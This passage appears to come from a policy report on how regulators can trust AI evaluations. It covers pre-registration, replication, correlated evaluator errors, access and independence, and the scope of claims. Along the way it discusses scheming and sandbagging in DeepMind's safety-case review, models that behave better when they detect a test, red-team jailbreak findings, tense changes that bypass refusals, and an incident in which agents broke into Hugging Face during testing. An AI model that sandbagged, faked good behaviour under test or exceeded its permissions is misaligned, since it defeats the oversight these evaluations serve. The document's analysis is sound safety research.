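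A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the testers published the string, but not that it was their only plan. A developer could publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the one under which its model passed. To prevent this, a register has to link every plan to an outcome. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a suitable rule. The auditors decide in advance how much total risk of a false positive they will accept, and every audit they start uses up part of it, even one that crashes. If they allow 5% in total and split it equally between five audits, each must meet a 1% standard.

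A hash also doesn't show that the testers registered their plan before seeing the results. The strongest assurance comes from registering before the results could exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered the configurations, exclusions and thresholds on 25 March 2026. It treated the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, as the real test and labelled results from five later models exploratory. An outside evaluator of a new model could provide similar assurance by registering before it receives access. A developer has usually been using its own model for some time, so its registration can't rule out earlier trials.

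An official may also have trouble finding out whether a result was part of a registered plan. *Evaluation Cards* includes pre-registration in its framework, but its online tool omits decisions made before a run because published results seldom report them. The paper expects separate registries to record these decisions.

### Changing a registered plan

Testers often find faults during a test, such as a task that nobody could complete. Keeping a broken task would make the result worse, so testers need to be able to amend the plan, and readers need to be able to see the amendment. In the physics study, the researchers never edit a registration after running experiments under it. They create a new version with its own hash, keep the original, and flag the change wherever they report results under the new version.

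*No Task Fails Every Time* applies a stricter rule. If the researchers fix the harness after a reserved model has run, that model no longer counts as a fresh test, and they must start that part again with another model. They named one replacement in advance. The rule stops them from adjusting the harness until the results improve. A regulator who must decide about a particular model can't replace it, but testers could keep a reserve of unused tasks for the same purpose.

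### The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials

In some evaluations, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how the two groups perform, for instance to see whether AI helps novices with biology lab work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering.

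Under the guidelines, researchers should register the trial in a public registry before it starts, keep a version history and report any deviations. They should name one main outcome in advance. If they later have to change it, they should report both the original and the revised analysis. They should also register their reasons for excluding participants, use the same scoring for people with and without AI, and set numerical limits at which they will pause or stop collecting data. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This lowers the chance of a false positive in a trial of a useless tool from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 200.

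They also grade transparency at four levels. At the first, researchers disclose whether they registered the study. At the second, they share the plan and other materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the registration is complete and was made before data collection. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. These distinctions are useful to a regulator because "pre-registered" in a report may mean only that the researchers say so.

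The guidelines acknowledge that registration gives weak protection if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. They don't cover benchmarks, which make up most AI evaluations, although much of their advice on registration could apply there too. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better research.

### Two registered studies that departed from their plans

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) compares AI models that extract relationships between people, places and things from documents. When the researchers kept the models' answers fixed and corrected the answer key, one model's clear lead over another became a slight deficit, too small to distinguish from a tie.

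They also propose three tiers of evidence for release decisions. T1, the top tier, is for registered results that have passed an audit. T2 is for unaudited results from several random starting points, and T3 is for results from only one. A T1 result that also passes a check for invalid outputs can support a decision to release. Results in the lower tiers can inform the decision but can't be the grounds for it.

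The study shows how hard it is to apply the word "registered". The researchers froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and logged 147 amendments. Some of the data already existed, including three training runs from September, and they describe their main results as "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered". They downgraded one of three registered comparisons to preliminary, partly because they tested a different statistic from the one named in the plan. They also kept predictions that failed, including one that the direction of an effect would agree in fewer than 80% of 15 runs. It agreed in 13, or 87%.

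The number of amendments is weak evidence of the quality of the work, because a careful team may log trivial changes that a careless one would not record. A regulator needs to know which amendments changed the claim, scoring, exclusions or threshold, and what the researchers had seen when they made them. A tier that requires only registration would not provide this information. Lu and colleagues disclose it, but a developer could meet the wording of T1 without doing so.

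*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways for a model to answer questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieves relevant passages and answers from them. The other first rewrites the papers as a wiki, which the model browses. The registration said that neither system would answer the test questions until the registry had accepted the plan, but the wiki run began 77 minutes before registration and finished 13 minutes after it.

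Cochran reports the breach and accepts that he might have seen some of the wiki's answers before the plan became final. But he had fixed the questions and scoring guide 43 hours before the run, and no judge scored an answer until 44 minutes after registration. He therefore had little opportunity to adjust the plan to fit the results, though only the registration time comes from the registry, and the other times come from his own files.

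His registered rules also changed one of his conclusions. He had predicted that the wiki would score at least two points higher on a ten-point scale, both for connecting findings across papers and for organising its answers. The main AI judge gave it a lead of exactly two points for organisation, which would have supported the prediction. But the plan required him to average two judges' scores if they differed too much. The average lead was 1.6 points, so he reported the prediction as only weakly supported. Without the rule, he could have reported the main judge's scores alone.

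### Red teaming and exploratory work

Red teamers may object that they can't plan a search for failures nobody has thought of. They follow up odd answers, change tactics and try things that no script would include. A team that had to register every message would probably find fewer problems.

Red teams don't have to register every message they send. Exploratory work looks for problems, while confirmatory work tests a stated claim under fixed rules, and only confirmatory work needs a full registration. For example, a red team might discover that a model explains how to break into a server when the user claims to be a teacher. To estimate how often this works, the team should write 200 new requests of that kind, register the scoring rule and then run them. It can't use the requests that led to the discovery, since it noticed them because they worked.

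The team can also register how it will search, including the number of campaigns, the hours, the testers' skills and their access to the model, and what will count as a serious failure. If the team then reports that it found nothing, readers know how much effort went into the search. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the team stopped after a day or left out a campaign that succeeded.

*No Task Fails Every Time* contains both confirmatory and exploratory results. The researchers labelled their results for two Claude models exploratory and left them out of every confirmatory total, but still reported them in full. They had also decided in advance how they would interpret a finding of no damage in those models.

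### Unregistered evidence of danger

A regulator shouldn't discount a reproduced demonstration of danger because nobody pre-registered the test, since one verified example proves that a model can do something. If a red team finds a prompt that makes a model write working malware, the regulator can check the finding by running the prompt again and testing the malware in isolation. The red team may have tried many prompts before one worked, but an attacker would do the same.

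The demonstration needs that check. If an automatic scorer wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will flag about ten in every thousand, and a critic could publish the most alarming of them.

Claims about how often a model does harm need pre-registration whether the reported rate is high or low. In the example of five set-ups, a critic who reports only the highest score could make an acceptable model look dangerous 23% of the time. A regulator should therefore be as suspicious of a high rate picked from several results as of a low one.

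A regulator can have good reason to investigate a model or briefly delay its release because of an unregistered warning, but an unregistered low score is a poor reason to clear it. Developers should also have to report dangerous behaviour that their staff find outside the registered test, because otherwise they could dismiss the most important finding as exploratory.

### Problems that remain in a registered test

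A test can be bad even if testers follow their registered plan exactly. Registering a run of AdvBench, for instance, would not make it a test of whether a model is safe to release.

Cochran's study illustrates several such problems. One of his registered predictions was that, on simple factual questions, the retrieval system would base its answers on the sources at least as well as the wiki did. The prediction succeeded by the registered rule. But the two AI judges hardly agreed on how well answers were based on the sources, with a rank correlation of 0.04 across all the answers, and the prediction would have failed on the second judge's scores alone. The comparison also used only three questions. Cochran limits his conclusions to the papers, questions, configuration and model he used, and notes that registration supplies "neither statistical power nor representativeness".

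Registration doesn't catch programming errors either. In a later, unregistered analysis, Cochran used an AI model to check whether the cited sources supported the systems' claims. The model classified 40% of the wiki's cited claims as supported and 19% of the retrieval system's. But his script had cut each cited passage to 1,500 characters, which affected nearly all of the retrieval system's claims and none of the wiki's. With full passages, the figures were 42% for the wiki and 54% for the retrieval system, putting the retrieval system ahead. Registering the script would have given it a reliable date but wouldn't have fixed the error. He found the error by having two people check a sample of 100 claims.

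A regulator can get more from pre-registration by reading the plan before the test starts. If the sample is too small or the tasks don't match the claim, the developer can still change them easily, and nobody yet knows which changes would favour the model. Once the results are in, any request for a better test will look like an objection to them.

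## Independent replication and the independence of evaluators

A developer can follow a registered plan exactly and still get a wrong result because of a badly written task, a faulty script or half-hearted elicitation. Other people can catch such an error only if they change the part of the evaluation that contains it. "Independently confirmed" in a system card could mean that outsiders counted the failures again, or that they spent months attacking the model with their own tools.

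### Five ways to repeat an evaluation

In the nonprofit's hacking test, the model completed none of 300 tasks. A second team could check that result in five ways.

| What the second team does | Errors it can expose | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescores the same transcripts | Successes that the first scorers overlooked, miscounts | Anything that went wrong before scoring |
| Reruns the same tasks in the same way | Luck, a temporary fault, the wrong model version | Flawed tasks, weak elicitation |
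| Writes new tasks of the same kind | Peculiar tasks, or tasks the model saw in training | Weak elicitation, a test that doesn't match the claim |
| Uses its own prompts, tools and harness | Weak or selectively reported elicitation | Flaws in any tasks it reuses |
| Tests the claim by another method | A test that measures the wrong thing | Errors that both methods share |

Independent replication means repeating an evaluation from the start, by people who do not answer to those who produced the first result. Rescoring doesn't count, and neither does a rerun by the developer's own staff, though both take little effort and are still worth doing. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, but all came from scoring the same attempts in different ways.

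A rerun is more useful if the second team also checks the harness. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs a well-known programming benchmark. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, so that models cannot copy it. If a developer had left that history in place, an exact rerun would reproduce the inflated score, while Epoch's version could expose it.

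New elicitation matters most when the first team found no sign of an ability. Suppose a model completes none of 300 hacking tasks in the first team's tests, then completes three of them when a second team builds better tools. The first result is still accurate for the weaker tools, but it is no longer good evidence that the model lacks the ability, so a regulator shouldn't average the two results.

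Testing with a different method can expose the most serious errors, but disagreements are harder to interpret. If one test finds that a model fails every task alone and another finds that it helps a professional attacker work faster, both may be right. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by NPR, warns that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or several agents together. UK AISI reports that government institutes agree on the need to test whole systems but have not settled how. Two competent teams could get different answers without either making a mistake.

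All five checks depend on what the first team shares. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their work where feasible. Rescoring requires the transcripts, while a rerun requires the tasks, the settings and continued access to the same model version. Usually only the developer can provide that access.

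### Why a second clean result may add little

Suppose each of two evaluators clears an unsafe model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both clear it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the chance is higher:

P(both clear it) = q<sup>2</sup> + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both clear it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. Adding the second evaluator therefore reduces the risk of a false clearance from 20% to 12%, whereas it would fall to 4% if their errors were independent.

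When evaluators' results are correlated, a second clean result gives a regulator much less evidence than an independent one would. Suppose an acceptable model gets a clean result 95% of the time and an unsafe model gets one 20% of the time. The first clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nearly five, and a second, independent one does so again. With a correlation of 0.5, an unsafe model that passes the first evaluation passes the second 60% of the time, so the second clean result divides the odds by only about 1.6.

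Adding more evaluators may not help if their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 can arise, for example, when a shared flaw makes every evaluator clear an unsafe model about 11% of the time, and each evaluator otherwise misses the danger independently 10% of the time. The chance that every evaluator clears the model is then 20% with one evaluator, 12% with two, and about 11% with three or more.

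| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | Errors with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

If evaluators share a flaw, the third, fourth and fifth add almost no new evidence. The regulator would do better to pay for one team that works differently.

Two evaluators can share a flaw without talking to each other. If both use the same benchmark, its bad tasks affect both results. If both use the same AI model to judge answers, and that model fails to recognise dangerous instructions in technical language, both will record those answers as harmless. They may also have the same training or rely on the developer's description of the threat. Changing the judge would correct only the scoring errors.

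The value of 0.5 is illustrative. A regulator could estimate the real correlation by giving several teams the same set of password-locked models, whose hidden abilities are known, and counting how often the teams miss the same abilities. Until then, a regulator can at least ask what two evaluations had in common before treating them as independent evidence.

Requiring two clean results, like requiring a low score in all five set-ups, also makes an acceptable model more likely to fail. If each evaluator wrongly fails an acceptable model 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them will fail it nearly 10% of the time.

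### How reruns repeated the flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Epoch reruns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check whether the change works. Developers widely used the benchmark to announce progress. OpenAI also treats tracking and forecasting such progress as part of its framework for managing dangerous capabilities.

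OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Another 64 runs would have confirmed that o3 had trouble with these tasks without revealing that the tasks were flawed.

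The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

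These flaws had survived an earlier review. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out such problems. If each reviewer had missed 20% of flawed tasks, their errors had been independent, and OpenAI had removed every task that any of them flagged, only about 14 flawed tasks would have got through, even if all 1,699 candidates had been flawed. At least 82 got through, so the reviewers either missed well over 20% of flawed tasks or tended to miss the same ones. The later reviewers also had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing.

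The second problem OpenAI found raised scores instead of lowering them, because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. The company had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the corrected code and its line numbers when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

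An evaluator can't assume that two such errors cancel out. A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed tasks would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further progress towards 100% might therefore have depended more on memorization than on skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, because models would pass them. Both errors matter when testing for dangerous abilities, since strict scoring can cause a false clearance and lenient scoring a false alarm. Auditors of safety tests should therefore sample both passes and failures.

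SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, turned out to have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. A second organisation that had rerun the old version would have confirmed scores based on the same faulty problems.

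If 30% of the nonprofit's hacking tasks were impossible to complete, its clean result would rest on 210 tasks instead of 300, and the upper bound on the model's success rate would rise modestly, from 1.0% to 1.4%. Broken tasks would matter more if the model had completed some tasks and scored just below a danger threshold. In either case, a regulator needs someone to read and attempt a sample of the tasks, because rerunning the evaluation won't reveal the problem.

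### When the tools and participants have changed

A replication can also disagree with the original study because conditions have changed since. In early 2025, METR studied whether AI tools helped 16 experienced software developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed AI, although they believed afterwards that it had sped them up, according to AI Engineer, a site for people who build AI software.

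METR's 2026 follow-up involved newer tools and a partly different group of participants, so finding a speed-up would not show that the first study was wrong. The tools might have improved, the developers might have learned to use them, or the new participants might differ from the old ones. People who rely on AI may also refuse to join a study that sometimes forbids it, which would leave out those who benefit most.

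Researchers could separate some of these explanations by keeping part of the original group and testing the old and new tools side by side, but only if the old model is still available. A regulator that expects to rely on a result for several years could therefore ask the developer to keep the tested version accessible to evaluators, who otherwise could not tell a failed replication from a change in the model.

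### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also replicate the reasoning that leads from test results to a decision claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, claiming that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

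1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026) reports an outside review of that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had the published safety case, the model card and DeepMind's general safety framework. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company. They checked the logic, read the cited sources, looked for counterexamples and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims. The steps they list do not include rerunning the tests.

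They rated the evidence using five verbal grades, which resemble evidence tiers, and rated narrow and broad claims separately.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the particular self-aware behaviours tested | Moderate |
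| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The reviewers tried to quantify this evidence with likelihood ratios but did not publish point estimates. The inputs were highly subjective, and the evidence overlapped. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities, which a more precise calculation could not settle.

Barrett and colleagues found a larger problem in the first part of DeepMind's argument, which held that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They point to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This took only access to a privileged channel and a failure of the usual checks, without any stealth. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight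 Capital, cost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

The two cases show that DeepMind needed evidence for its premise, though both were accidents and so don't show that a deliberate saboteur could get past the same checks. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported the premise only with an analogy to human employees, not with formal threat modelling, case studies or other empirical evidence.

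After three months, the reviewers still could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research. They did not know which employees would use the model, what oversight applied to them, or whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. DeepMind may have had unpublished analyses that answered some of these questions.

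The review is therefore good evidence that the published argument does not justify a high-stakes decision, but the reviewers do not claim to show that the model could scheme. Their standards may also have been demanding for what DeepMind intended. They judged the case as if it supported deployment, assumed they should try to show the system was unsafe, and counted departures from a format they had chosen. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used. The reviewers explain most of these choices, and they praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument that others could attack.

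It is encouraging for regulators that about four months of one person's work exposed weaknesses that rerunning DeepMind's tests would have missed. But three months is a long time when a company wants to release a model, and a reviewer with access to staff could have settled several of the open questions in one meeting.

### Who pays, who controls access and who may publish

A technically excellent evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. NPR reports that outside evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to protect them. An evaluator that expects more work from a company has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asks for a particular result. This incentive matters most for judgement calls, such as whether to spend another week on elicitation after finding nothing.

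Refusing all company money would be the cleanest solution, but few other funders can pay for this work. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests nonprofit auditors funded by a mix of companies, governments and donors, so that they could survive losing any one funder. This would reduce the pressure from any one company, though perhaps not the pressure to stay on good terms with the industry as a whole. A regulator could go further by collecting fees from developers and choosing the evaluator itself.

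Regulators often can't judge an evaluator's conflicts because reports don't mention them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access, both of which take a few sentences to disclose.

A company can influence evaluators it doesn't pay, because it controls their access to its models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, based on a review of seven major companies' policies, points out that researchers need accounts, which the companies can restrict. Companies also block some requests that researchers would need to make to find safety problems. A researcher who loses an account partway through testing can't easily prove what the remaining tests would have shown.

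Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators working with a company's permission often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can weaken their tests and confidence in the results.

An evaluator's right to publish matters because a developer could otherwise release only the favourable reports. If a developer hires three evaluators who each independently have a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model, there is a 49% chance that it will receive at least one favourable report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that auditors commit in advance to publishing their results when the model launches. But it also lets the developer specify which tests it wants, so the developer could still leave out a test it expects the model to fail.

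A company can reasonably ask to redact instructions that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion. The evaluator should be free to say it disagreed with a redaction.

Company policies rarely require replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at the time 50% on this point. In that policy, Anthropic committed to publishing key materials and consulting outside experts, but did not require third parties to repeat the results.

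Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. AEF-1, the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. These organisations know first-hand how companies restrict their work, but if regulators relied on AEF-1, they would be judging the organisations by a definition of independence that the organisations wrote.

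*Evaluation Cards* reported in June 2026 that experts were already responding to its list of recommended practices in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The study may lead to wider agreement. Regulators can use such a study to learn which practices specialists accept and where auditors and officials want different things, but not whether following those practices makes evaluations more accurate.

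### Deeper access and better evidence

Outside evaluators have often tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too shallow. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons: a model could cause serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

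In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The incident has been cited as a reason to embed evaluators in AI companies, because the problem arose well before the final version of a model existed and an evaluator who saw only that version could not have caught it. The argument is strong for claims about what happens inside a company. It is less clear that every test of a finished model needs an embedded team, since an outsider with ordinary access can show that a public chatbot gives dangerous answers.

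Deeper access can also help with models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May for white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would fool two outside teams that study only its answers. A team that can inspect the internals might notice the deception, so its errors should be less correlated with those of the other two.

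Apollo has an interest in this argument, because companies might choose it for the work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, for a first round of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

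Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection to relying on such schemes in its title, and asks how to make the results of this new access useful. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator could have a company badge, read every document and still run a test that doesn't match the claim. A press release that says "independent experts had full access" describes the conditions of the evaluation without reporting what the experts found.

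The two positions are compatible. Access determines which claims an evaluator can test, and the evidence comes from the tests it carries out. The DeepMind reviewers could expose a weak premise using public documents, but however skilled they were, they could not have learned which employees used the model. An auditor at one of the higher AI Assurance Levels could find out, but would still have to report what it checked and found.

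Working inside a company may also make an evaluator's errors more like the company's own. Embedded evaluators use the company's tools, talk to its staff every day and may adopt its view of which risks are realistic. Suppose the company's testers miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If an outside team also misses it 20% of the time, but independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. An embedded team might miss it only 10% of the time, but if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the company's testers, both will miss it 8% of the time, twice as often as with the outside team.

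These numbers are invented, and deep access could easily reduce an evaluator's errors by more than in this example. The example is a reason to protect an embedded team's independence. The team can write its own threat scenarios before reading the company's, as Barrett and colleagues recommend for reviewers of safety cases, and use its own scorers and some secret tasks. A separate outside team can attack the same model without seeing the company's or the embedded team's results. If a regulator can fund only two evaluations, one from inside and one from outside will usually be better than two of the same kind.

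## Limiting a claim to the population tested

A bounded population scope is an explicit limit on the model versions, users, tasks, conditions and period to which a claim applies. Without one, a regulator can't tell which situations the evidence covers. For example, an internal team and an external team can both find that a model fails every hacking task they give it, and still not know how it will behave after release, when the users, tools and tasks are different.

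### The populations behind one result

A test's sample includes its model versions, users, harness, safeguards and period, as well as the tasks people usually think of. Testers usually include far fewer examples of each of these than they do tasks, as in the nonprofit's hacking test.

| Population | What the nonprofit tested | What the release may involve |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Several versions from before the release | The released version and its updates |
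| Tasks | 300 tasks based on old software flaws | New flaws in live systems |
| Users | The nonprofit's own staff | Novices, professionals and skilled attackers |
| Harness and safeguards | The nonprofit's tools, with and without safety filters | Customers' own tools, and filters that the developer may change |
| Time | Three weeks | Months or years |

The upper bound of 1.0% on the model's success rate accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. The nonprofit used its own staff and tools, not a random sample of those an attacker might use, so it cannot calculate a similar bound for them. Running 3,000 tasks would tighten the bound but would not show how the model performs with better tools.

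Gaps in scope are easy to miss. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results mentions safeguards only for Sol. If OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards, some of the improvement might be due to them rather than to the model.

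### A template for stating the scope

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for a properly limited claim. The researcher fills in:

- the people and tasks studied;
- the kind of access they had to AI;
- the estimated effect on a human outcome, with a confidence interval;
- what the researchers compared it with;
- the period of the study;
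- the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence.

In METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, for example, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. Allowing them to use AI increased their time per task by an estimated 19%, compared with tasks on which they could not use it. Applying this estimate to novices, unfamiliar projects or newer tools requires more evidence. A complete claim would also give the confidence interval.

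The claim "AI slows programmers down" omits nearly all of this information. The guidelines advise reviewers to suspect overreach when a claim can't be made to fit the template, and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. Evaluators could adapt the template for benchmarks by replacing the human outcome with a score and the control group with a positive control or another test condition.

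### Why a clean result doesn't carry over by itself

Kaur calls the mix of prompts in the test Q and the mix in real use P. A clean result limits the harm rate under Q, but on its own it doesn't limit the rate under P, because harm in real use may come from requests that the test hardly covers.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a user pastes in a long document, and never otherwise. Such prompts make up 1 in 10,000 of the testers' pool but 30% of real use. If the testers draw 520 prompts, there is a 95% chance that none contains a long document. They would then report an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. That bound is correct for their pool, where the true rate is 0.01%, but the rate in real use would be 30%.

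To extend the bound to real use, the testers need what Kaur calls a linking assumption, which states how P and Q are related. For instance, they could assume that no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test. If w is 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. In the example of long documents, w is 3,000, so the bound is far above 100% and useless. Justifying the value of w also takes data about real use that an outside evaluator may not have.

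Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary use, represented by 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the chat queries. On a neural-network measure of similarity in meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. By both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary queries. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chats, so clean results on both would not show that a model is harmless in ordinary use.

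The gap is unsurprising, because the designers wrote these prompts to resemble attacks. Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attackers may send prompts much like those in AdvBench, but there seems to be no large public collection of their messages to check this against. Kaur considers it more urgent to build such a collection than to enlarge the benchmarks. How similar two prompts look is also only a rough guide to how a model will behave, since changing a prompt's tense can be enough to bypass a refusal. The measurements show that a linking assumption needs support, but not that every such assumption is false.

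### One model under two harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the prompts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, and it scores models on how efficiently they play compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

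| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who tested several effort levels under only one harness and assumed the result applied to the other would have been wrong.

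ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with features its developer designed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that evaluators should use the settings of the company's deployed products. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for claims about products that use these settings. For claims about dangerous abilities, a regulator should also use the higher score, as with the choice among five set-ups.

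People easily lose track of the harness when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, although Astra's score came from a different one. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison makes the difference look nearly thirteenfold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two harnesses.

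Neither score supports a claim about open-ended work, because the games have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

### A clinical study of 34 models under six conditions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In the study, a high-risk error is a wrong answer that clinicians had labelled as one that could seriously harm a patient if someone acted on it. Dangerous overconfidence means that a model chose such an answer and mostly repeated it when asked again.

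| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| With a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
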